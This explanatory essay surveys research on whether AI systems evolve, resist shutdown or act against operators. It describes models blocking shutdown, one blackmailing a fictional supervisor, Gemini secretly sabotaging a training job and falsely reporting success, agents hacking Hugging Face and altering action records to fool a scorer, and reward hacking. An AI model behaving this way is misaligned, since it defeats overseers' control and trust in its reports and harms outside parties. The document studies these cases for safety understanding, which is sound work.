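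Following an instruction to replicate is also different from deciding to do so. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that people with few resources may soon be able to deploy self-replicating agents, but notes that the AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts. Pan and colleagues, however, describe cases in which a system copied itself without an explicit instruction. While working on an unrelated task, it came across signs, planted by the researchers, that people intended to shut it down.

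Copying could also begin as a side effect of ordinary work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to keep a computer service available while an automatic process periodically removes parts of it. Starting more copies of itself might be a sensible way to do this, so an agent could multiply without any wish to survive. Its operators might not notice that their instructions had given it a reason to do so.

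### Agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the program for breeding coding agents on which Boudry disagrees with Müller's group, meets all four conditions for selection. The underlying language model stays the same, but the code around it varies, including the agent's tools and its method for checking its own work. A modified agent inherits most of this code from its parent, and agents that score well have more offspring. A machine produces the variation, but the selection is artificial because people chose the tests.

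Agents can also change while they work, without any such breeding program. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) examines how learning from their own experience affects agents' safety. It reports harmful, unintended changes, which it calls "misevolution", in agents' weights, memories, tools and workflows (the series of steps an agent follows to produce an answer).

One coding agent went through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and kept notes on the strategies that worked. Before this, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. With the notes, and no change to its weights, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

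A simulated customer-service agent changed more suddenly. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds of conversations, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Although its training had ended, it learned from this that refunds earn high ratings and began reward hacking, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

Shao and colleagues also gave leading models invented memories of past successes in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 per cent of 40 cases, models such as GPT-5 repeated what had earned good ratings even though it harmed the user or the business. One medical agent, for example, told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. Without the memories, the models never made such harmful choices. Because the researchers wrote the memories themselves, the experiment shows that models will follow bad lessons, but it does not measure how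 often agents learn them.

The workflow experiment comes closest to breeding. A search program tried different workflows for 20 rounds, and the researchers kept the one that solved the most programming problems. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The winning workflow generated three answers and combined them, and it tended to favour the most detailed one, which for a harmful request could also be the most dangerous. The score measured only success at programming, so workflows lost no points for being less safe.

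Simple fixes were only partly effective. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4 per cent.

These changes show that a harmful habit can last from one task to the next without a developer choosing it. Most of them are not evolution by selection, because a single agent altered itself and no variant left more copies than another. If a company copied the customer-service agent together with its memory, every copy would start out with the lesson that refunds earn high ratings.

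### Which models do people keep?

Outside the laboratory, a model's success depends mostly on companies, users and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The AI Security Institute found a possible sign that developers who are behind train their models to suit popular benchmarks. The best open models caught up with the leading closed ones after about four months on an index of these benchmarks, but took up to eight months on the longer tasks set by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. However, open models may simply be worse at long tasks.

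Users might favour models that make them feel attached. In the institute's representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33 per cent had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year, and 4 per cent did so every day. The institute also studied a Reddit community for users of Character.AI, a chatbot companion service. During one outage, people posted at more than 30 times the usual hourly rate. Many described anxiety, restlessness and other symptoms resembling withdrawal.

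This is good evidence that some people depend on chatbots, but it does not show that the chatbots they depend on leave more copies. To show that, researchers would have to compare equally capable and equally expensive versions and find that companies kept the more addictive ones longer or gave them to more people.

In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o underwent selection both against flattery and in favour of users' attachment. In April the company withdrew an update within days because it made the model flatter people excessively. OpenAI thought training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then restored the older model for paying customers after many users protested. Some were attached to GPT-4o, while others may have preferred its writing or been used to the way it worked. OpenAI made the final decision both times, but its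 customers strongly influenced the second.

Selection for one trait can also change another. In the institute's studies of political persuasion, training a model to be more persuasive tended to make its claims less accurate. If customers preferred persuasive models, accuracy could fall even though no customer wanted it to.

Once people have downloaded an AI model, its developer cannot recall or repair their copies, although it can still withdraw a chatbot that it runs itself. Users can also cheaply remove the downloaded model's safeguards. People still choose which open models to copy and modify, but no single company or government controls those choices.

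### When should regulators step in?

Rana and Singh propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing safety checks to help regulators tell when an agent is getting close to uncontrolled evolution. Existing checks mostly concern a model's abilities and intended use. The new assessment would cover the whole agent, including its memory and tools. Rana and Singh give the example of Continual Harness, a system in which an agent improves its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run.

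Besides limits on renting computers and unsupervised deployment, Rana and Singh want developers to run agents in isolated environments, keep independent logs of risky actions, and carry out shutdown tests they have specified in advance. The tests would include unfamiliar conditions, because an agent that stops when told to in a familiar setting might not do so elsewhere. Rana and Singh also want tests for deception to account for inheritance, since a deceptive agent is more dangerous if its variants can persist and spread.

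Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of their proposals are rules that a developer either follows or breaks. Regulators could get earlier warning by tracking the average number of working copies that each agent starts without human approval, much as epidemiologists track the average number of people each patient infects. If the average were 0.7, 100 unauthorised copies would start 70 more, those 70 would start 49, and the copying would eventually stop. If it were 1.2, the 100 would start 120, those 120 would start 144, and the number would keep growing until the copies ran short of computers.

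Rules for developers would be less effective against people who run modified open models and keep no records. For those models, regulators would probably need help from cloud computing companies, which could look for agents that open accounts or start copies by themselves.

### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

AI could also take part in evolution without copying itself. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that people and their AI devices could become a single unit of selection. Something similar happened when two independent microbes merged into the ancestor of all complex cells. Biologists call such a change a major transition in individuality because organisms that once reproduced separately become parts of a new individual.

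Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy its contents to a device for each child. The pairs of person and device would vary, and children would inherit both their parents' genes and the contents of their parents' devices. If some pairs had more children because of how the person and the device worked together, natural selection would act on the pairs.

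Rainey calls an outside arrangement of this kind a scaffold, and he demonstrates the idea with bacteria. Researchers put equal numbers of red and green cells into each of 60 wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of these communities and used each one to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the green cells, which grew faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities with the most even mixture, which looked yellow, both colours survived because selection between communities overcame the green cells' advantage within them.

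The experiment shows that rules imposed from outside can turn a mixed group into a unit of selection. The bacteria could not escape those rules, but a law about inherited devices would depend on people obeying it for many generations. AI models also change much faster than people reproduce. Someone who inherited a parent's device as a child would probably replace its software many times before having children, so little of the original might be left to pass on.

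Rainey was confident in 2023, when he called such transitions "imminently realizable". Three years later, Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes his analysis of humans and AI as speculative. He now sets out three routes:

- AI systems persist and shape human evolution without reproducing;
- AI systems reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people;
- people pass AI systems on to their children.

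He places today's language models on the first route. Companies retrain and update them, so they improve over time without having offspring.

Rainey also suggests that businesses could become units of selection. They already vary and compete, but they do not normally produce new businesses that resemble them. This could change if an AI system held a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions. Someone could copy the system to a new company, which would hire its own staff and run in much the same way. Competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that produced the most successors, and companies would tend to keep employees who did what the AI required. Selection between businesses could happen much faster than selection between families.

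Rainey warns that humans could end up essential but subordinate, like the mitochondrion. It descends from one of the two microbes that formed complex cells, and it supplies the cell with energy but has lost most of its genes. As in Butler's letter of 1863, people would lose control gradually, without machines having to revolt.

### What would uncontrolled selection look like?

AI systems meet each of the four conditions in some form, but people are involved in all of them:

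| Condition | In ordinary use | In laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | People and companies copy models | Some agents copy themselves when told to, with files and a computer supplied |
| Variation | Developers and users modify models | Agents also change their own code, notes and workflows |
| Inheritance | New versions reuse earlier weights, data or designs | Changes an agent makes carry over to later tasks or versions |
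| Unequal success | Companies, users and benchmarks favour some models | Researchers choose the tests that decide which agents do well |

Uncontrolled selection would require agents to meet all four conditions at once, without people keeping the process going. A single escape, such as that of the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026, would not be enough, because escaping does not by itself amount to reproducing.

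To show that AI systems are evolving outside human control, investigators would first have to find agents running on computers without permission and trace several generations in which one agent started the next. They would also have to find an inherited difference, such as being harder for security software to detect, and show that it helped some variants leave more copies. Finally, they would have to rule out the possibility that a person was secretly releasing improved versions, as virus writers do.

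If the same hard-to-detect variant became more common after security sweeps in several unconnected networks, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers could then run it alongside the ordinary kind in an isolated copy of those networks, with nobody updating either one, and see whether it again became more common.

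## Do AI systems resist being switched off or act against their operators?

In tests since 2025, some AI systems have blocked their own shutdown, threatened to blackmail a fictional supervisor, and secretly sabotaged a simulated experiment. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents took part in a real break-in at another company. Sceptics argue that AI systems have no reason to turn on people, because machines never evolved a drive to survive or dominate. But in most of these cases the systems seem to have been trying to finish a task or score well on it, and there is little sign that they valued survival for its own sake.

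### The case against a survival instinct

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the sceptics' case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution, when clever primates gained status and had more offspring. In their view, intelligence is only the ability to acquire knowledge and use it to pursue a goal, and does not determine what the goal is. AI systems never went through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

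LeCun and Zador also point to other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely and have no clear dominance hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. Males of both species do fight, but over mates. LeCun and Zador take this as a sign that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

*Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a half-joking Facebook post in which LeCun wrote that robots taking over the world would require "many stupid engineering mistakes". He compared such robots to a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off.

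The psychologist Steven Pinker is another prominent sceptic. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* cites his complaint that the debate relies on "superintelligence", an incoherent term with a prefix from comic books. Boudry himself thinks the word "goal" causes much of the confusion. He argues that an animal's goals are drives that persist across situations, including a deep impulse to stay alive, whereas a program's goal is only a narrow target, and a language model does nothing unless someone asks it something.

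Boudry and Friederich point out that cattle and pigs still struggle when people try to kill them, because thousands of years of breeding have not removed the instinct their wild ancestors evolved. Unlike these animals, AI systems have no wild ancestors from which to inherit such an instinct.

This argument is a strong reply to the view that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically want to rule, but a weaker reason to expect machines to obey. LeCun and Zador conclude that robots will remain under human command. However, a machine without instincts could still resist people if that helped it reach a goal people had given it.

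### The robot that blocks its off switch

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. In Bostrom's version, quoted in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), some intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. These aims are called instrumental goals, and the standard example is staying switched on.

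Stuart Russell imagined a robot fetching coffee. Suppose its only goal is to deliver the coffee, it will certainly succeed if it stays on, and there is a 20 per cent chance that its owner will press its off switch. If blocking the switch cuts that chance to 1 per cent, the robot's chance of delivering the coffee rises from 80 to 99 per cent. This gives the robot a reason to block the switch even if it has no fear of death, and the same would be true if its job were to tidy a room.

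More generally, let U be the value the agent places on what happens if nobody presses the switch, and P the value it places on what happens if somebody does. Let g be the chance of a press if the agent leaves the switch alone, and f the lower chance if it interferes. The benefit of interfering is

[(1 − f)U + fP] − [(1 − g)U + gP] = (g − f)(U − P)

For the coffee robot, the benefit is (0.20 − 0.01) × (1 − 0), or 0.19. The benefit is positive whenever the agent prefers to stay on and negative if it prefers to be off, in which case it would do better to press the switch itself. Thorstad describes a more general theorem, proved by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in 2024, that has the same consequence.

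The argument counters one of LeCun and Zador's points by showing that a machine could resist shutdown without a survival instinct, but it depends on several assumptions.

First, the robot cares only about coffee. If it also cared about its owner's wishes, defying them would reduce the value it places on blocking the switch. A reduction of 0.3, for example, would lower that value from 0.99 to 0.69, less than the 0.80 it expects from leaving the switch alone. Thornley's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the agent doesn't mind whether it has tampered with the switch.

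A request can also change what an agent prefers. When Thorstad tells his dog to drop something disgusting, the dog obeys, although it would have eaten the thing if he had said nothing. Similarly, a robot could prefer to stay on until somebody asks it to switch off.

The argument also assumes that the agent pursues its goals consistently and understands that someone may switch it off. Even if many agents resisted shutdown in ordinary situations, they might not resist when continuing to operate would cause a catastrophe. Thorstad points out that a catastrophe would interfere with many goals too.

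Whether real AI systems resist being switched off depends on the goals they acquired in training, which only tests can show. A good test also has to distinguish between two kinds of resistance. An agent might block a shutdown because it would interrupt the current task. It might also do so because training gave it a lasting tendency to keep itself running whatever the task, and only this tendency would resemble a survival instinct.

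### Do models let people switch them off?

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems, which each model called up one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned the model that using the command again would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered further problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

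When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when they said the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2 per cent when they said the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising because the models had a task to complete and nothing indicated that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He also notes that the problem lay largely with Grok 4, and that none of the models could do serious harm in this test.

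Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines the same set-up using Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning. It concludes that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. The resistance vanished once the researchers stated clearly in the instructions that complying with the shutdown came first.

Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the researchers explained that complying meant continuing to request the next problem. It also disappeared when they explained that they were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one. A system that wanted to survive should have resisted more after hearing that.

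Ambiguous instructions therefore explain most of this behaviour, though not all of Grok 4's. The behaviour could still cause harm, because an agent that stops only after careful instructions is hard to control, and somebody trying to stop a malfunctioning agent in an emergency may not word the request well.

In the original test, the models were doing work people had given them and may not have known that anyone would object if they continued, so their behavior fell short of a revolt. Grok 4 came closer when it kept working after being told to let the shutdown interrupt its task, because its operators had by then withdrawn the order it was following.

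In a University of California study described by Fortune (2026), models also acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models were present in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing human patterns of empathy, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". These explanations are tentative, but self-preservation alone would not explain why a model protects another one.

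### Blackmail in a simulated office

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, described an experiment that attracted a lot of attention. As Thorstad recounts, the model had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

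Anthropic ran tests of this kind on models from several developers and called the behaviour agentic misalignment. The highest blackmail rate it reported for any model was 96 per cent. In other scenarios, models leaked company secrets or, in an extreme case, took actions that could have led to someone's death.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces passages from Anthropic's report as study material. In those passages, Anthropic attributes the behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion, and says it knew of no such case in real use.

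The blackmail meets two of the three conditions for a revolt, at least within the simulation. The model had information that the supervisor wanted to switch it off, and it threatened the supervisor to prevent this. The remaining condition, about the machine's aim, is harder to judge. The model may have been trying to stay on to continue its assigned work, as the coffee robot would, or to survive for its own sake, and the threat would have looked the same in either case. It may also have been following a pattern from fiction.

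A rate of 96 per cent is weak evidence of how often AI systems would blackmail people in real offices, because the researchers gave the model a damaging secret, a deadline and the means to make a threat, and few real situations combine all three. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the behaviour in these tests.

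### Sabotage and leaks in the 2026 tests

Lynch and colleagues looked for new problems in 14 models from six developers. They simulated workplaces in which an AI agent could do harm, used an automated tester to run the models through them, then read the transcripts. The clearest case of a system working against its operators involved Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In this scenario, Gemini was the main research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The team planned to train a model to remove internal patterns connected with introspection. According to the project's messages, Gemini had objected twice that the model would lose the ability to withdraw its consent. The project leader had replied that the decision was final and restricted Gemini's posting in the discussion.

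Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the job, the team would notice and restart it, so it needed "to intervene subtly". It altered the job so that the training appeared to run normally but did not remove anything. It considered whether to mention this in its status report, decided not to, and reported success. When the project leader asked directly whether the run had used the approved material, Gemini admitted what it had done. It later wrote that it had hidden its actions to avoid detection.

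The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the job in 19 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made one hidden change. The other ten models made no hidden changes, but many of them interfered openly, pausing the job or changing files and telling the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in two.

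There were too few runs to rank the models. A model that made no hidden changes in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 16 per cent, by the method Lynch and colleagues use to calculate uncertainty. They also developed the scenario by trying versions on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a different version might have led a different model to make hidden changes.

Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model, that the situation might be an evaluation. It sabotaged the job covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. This small difference doesn't show that suspecting a test caused the sabotage, and Gemini expressed no such suspicion in the run described above.

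Of these tests, this one comes closest to the definition of a revolt. Despite being overruled, Gemini deceived the team to stop an experiment they wanted. Nobody had told it to protect the model in training. However, the researchers wrote the message history in which Gemini had already objected, so they supplied part of the motive. The aim was Gemini's own in the sense that its operators in the story opposed it, but without the script, Gemini might not have had that aim.

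Another scenario shows that obedience can be a greater problem than resistance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the assistant on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. In one run, it sent investors a misleading final figure, drafted a reply that didn't mention the payment, and removed the payment from the accounts when the founder asked. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite board meeting minutes.

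In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 passed evidence from the laptop to a lawyer. After the founder told it to stop taking actions, it also warned the investors not to rely on the figure. It defied the person it worked for, but the investors were better off than with the obedient version. A developer who removed every tendency to defy users would also prevent warnings like this one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

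The most serious known incident happened outside a simulation. In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular software weakness to obtain a hidden string of data. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in public products. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

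Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the public repository of AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

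The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

#### What were the agents after?

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs cannot be broken into through the intended weakness, and the agents could not choose an easier task. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

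The agents soon worked out how to get the right answers by cheating. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that its scorer, the program that marks the results, would check how they got each answer. So they began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face to look for information about how the scorer worked.

METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely.

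The agents were wrong about OpenAI's version of the scorer, which did not check how they had found the answers. They could have submitted the answers days earlier and received full marks, so the attack did not improve their scores.

#### Did they know it was wrong?

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI had not known it was hacking and was just completing a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also said the models had no malicious intent.

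The transcripts support the point about malice but not the claim that the agents did not know. METR found that the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, but also that its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. It concluded, "We should continue."

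Ethical objections seldom stopped the agents. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, calling it manipulative, even though the agents were already using stolen access. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

#### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some agents took risks that could end their own runs, which they should have protected if they had wanted above all to survive. Coordinating agents looked for others with little time left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". Another agent, asked to end its run early, hesitated to give up its remaining time but decided that the information would be worth more to the others.

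Such sacrifices suggest that the agents did not put much value on continuing to run. But according to OpenAI, some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and gathered passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group. This matches Bostrom's prediction that agents with different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate aims, though here the main aims were resources and information rather than self-preservation.

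#### What they hid, and from whom

At least 20 per cent of the agents whose transcripts METR examined showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent altered it in small tests. Their aim was to deceive the scorer, which they believed would read the record. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, although some agents gave harmful files innocent descriptions when uploading them to Hugging Face.

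These findings call for caution. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were studying. METR says it cannot rule out that the agents deliberately misled the investigators.

#### Was it a revolt?

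The agents knew they had gone beyond what people had authorised, which probably meets the condition of knowing that people would object. They also broke through their operators' controls, and their attack harmed an outside company. But most of them were trying to get a high score, as OpenAI had trained them to do, which makes this reward hacking on a very large scale. The clearest sign of an aim that nobody had assigned is that some agents put effort into helping the group at the expense of their own tasks.

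OpenAI thinks the cooperation came from training agents to work together on shared tasks. It also found that during one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and the training rewarded this. Both explanations involve habits that people reinforced by accident, and neither requires the agents to have a grievance or a wish to be free.

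The incident was alarming even if it was not a revolt. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, said it might be the last warning people get.

Lynch and colleagues describe a smaller incident involving an agent running on OpenClaw, a program that gives AI agents broad access to a user's tools. After a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected a change the agent had proposed, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. The volunteer had neither made nor run the agent, so this was not a revolt against its operators.

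### Is it really deception?

Boudry argues that AI systems only appear to deceive people. In biology, he says, deception means sending false information in a way that benefits the sender's survival or reproduction. A moth doesn't know what the misleading patterns on its wings do, but the genes behind them spread because predators are fooled. A language model gains no such benefit once it is in use, because whether it is copied in future doesn't depend on whether a particular lie succeeds. He compares a deceptive chatbot to one that declares its undying love, since both imitate human behaviour without the interests behind it.

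Under this definition, the small robots in Lausanne that evolved to shine their lights away from food would count as deceivers, because their misleading signals helped their genomes to spread. Gemini would not, although it rejected open resistance, secretly changed an experiment and then left the change out of its report. Most people who worry about deceptive AI are probably thinking of behaviour like Gemini's. They want to know whether a system will plan to mislead them, and care little whether its descendants benefit.

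Gemini's written reasoning is good evidence of a plan, but it isn't conclusive. Lynch and colleagues warn that what a model writes may not reflect how it arrives at an action. In this case, Gemini's actions fit its reasoning. It omitted the change from its report and disclosed it only when the project leader's questions left little room for another answer, which a simple misunderstanding would not explain.

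Boudry's claim that successful deception brings a model no advantage also applies better to models in use than to models in training. Rewarding a successful cheat during training makes similar cheating more likely. Deception can therefore become more common because it succeeds, even though this doesn't meet his biological definition.

People also disagree about whether AI systems have drives at all. Séb Krier, who works at Google, criticised the forecasters at the AI Futures Project for assuming that advanced AI must come as a single entity with drives of its own. They replied that AI developers routinely talk about a model's motivations because this helps predict its behaviour. Boudry sides with Krier and cites Eric Drexler's observation that many AI systems consist of several models that run briefly for particular jobs, with no lasting entity behind them.

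The Hugging Face incident makes that last point less reassuring. The agent that started the main message board had a limited budget. When a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, the first agent gave it notes on the work so far, and the new agent went on to direct hundreds of others. The project continued without needing any single agent to last throughout. One reader replied to Boudry that agents with coherent goals over long periods will probably arrive soon, and cited this incident as a reason.

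Whether the agents had interests of their own makes little difference to the people affected. Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers either way, and Gemini's team would have released the wrong model if nobody had asked the right questions. Boudry accepts that the appearance of deception "can be worrying enough", since a system that imitates a deceptive person can do much of what that person would do.

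The dispute matters more for prevention. If a system misleads people in order to finish a task, developers can change the task, stop rewarding success achieved by cheating, and let agents give up when they are stuck. These measures would do much less against a system that hid lasting aims of its own. Clearer instructions are sometimes enough, as they were for most models in the shutdown tests, but they would not have been enough in July 2026. ExploitGym's instructions already told the agents to use only the intended weakness, and the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it.

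## Do AI systems learn rebellion from the stories people tell about them?

AI systems probably do learn some of their behavior from what people write about AI, but nobody has shown that stories of machine revolt caused the blackmail in Anthropic's tests. In controlled experiments, models trained on text about well-behaved AI chose harmful actions less often. Models whose training text hardly mentioned AI also chose them less often, but the reduction was smaller. These effects were largest in tests that resembled the training text. When OpenAI tried a similar experiment on a more capable model, the effects mostly disappeared in realistic tests.

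### How a story could turn into behaviour

A newly pretrained model given the opening of a ghost story will probably add a ghost. Post-training teaches it to play one character, the helpful assistant, but developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet. In an unfamiliar situation, it may fall back on patterns from pretraining.

The blackmail test, with its planned shutdown and its supervisor's secret affair, reads like the opening of a thriller, and the model could have been continuing the story. If machines fight back in most stories that begin like this, fighting back is a likely continuation. The model could write a threat without wanting to survive, just as a novelist can write a blackmailer's letter without wanting the money.

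Non-fiction could have the same effect. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Pretraining* that models can absorb plain statements and apply them elsewhere, so a research paper that warns of deceptive AI might influence a model as much as a film plot does. They call the result self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from a 2025 essay by Alexander Turner of Google DeepMind. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner describes the idea as still "pretty hypothetical".

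### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

In May 2026 Anthropic published its research into why Claude 4 had resorted to blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three hypotheses:

- training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour;
- other training, such as training in practical skills, had produced it as a side effect;
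- safety training had left gaps, where Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think the blackmail was largely due to gaps in safety training. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, but in the blackmail test Claude worked by itself with access to email.

In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved significantly more often when its AI character had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Kutasov and colleagues think the other names detached the model from the character that safety training had shaped, but it misbehaved quite often even as Claude. The result fits the idea that safety training leaves gaps, but it doesn't show which stories filled them, because a model that stops playing Claude could imitate a ruthless human character as easily as a hostile machine.

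Kutasov and colleagues also gave smaller Claude models further training that rewarded harmless behaviour. Misbehaviour fell during this training, and they concluded that neither kind of training had caused the problem. This is good evidence about harmlessness training but much weaker evidence about training in skills such as programming, because the rewards were for harmlessness.

#### Better stories

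If Claude had fallen back on bad expectations about AI, giving it better ones should help. Kutasov and colleagues trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens (words and word fragments) of new fiction. The stories portrayed an AI that followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. They did not deal with blackmail or the other test situations. After ordinary chat training, the model misbehaved significantly less than one that had received the same chat training without the stories.

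A larger collection reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. That reduction can't be attributed to the stories alone, because the collection also included documents about the constitution, many of them in the style of blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

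Many of those 12,000 stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. They described a character's thoughts as it set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm. Kutasov and colleagues believe the focus on psychological health mattered, but they accept that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked.

#### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues tried another remedy, which used no stories. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Its average rate of misbehaviour across the tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1 per cent.

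They then wrote a dataset of chats in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should act more freely without human approval. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the temptation examples. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

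### What the experiments showed and what the headlines claimed

These experiments show that good stories, alone or combined with other documents, can make a model misbehave less, but not that bad stories caused the misbehaviour. Training on the advice dataset, in which a worried engineer receives advice, also greatly reduced misbehaviour, but this doesn't imply that Claude blackmailed people because it had read too little advice of that kind.

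Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it by removing science fiction from its pretraining data.

News reports gave this guess much more weight. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), presents it as Anthropic's finding, and Ars Technica's, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), is similar. Both articles quote Anthropic as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The words are Anthropic's, but they probably come from a social media thread that, according to Ars Technica, accompanied the research. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's version for general readers, attributes the behavior to the pretrained model and the failure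 of post-training to correct it, and does not name science fiction as the source.

The Next Web's account leaves out the gap in safety training, which is the main explanation in the research and the part a developer can most easily fix. It adds Reddit threads about Skynet and fan fiction about HAL, which Kutasov and colleagues never mention. It also describes the remedy as stories about AI characters in the same predicament, although the stories were written to avoid that predicament. IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* reports that a name change made blackmail more likely, but the published comparison was about research sabotage.

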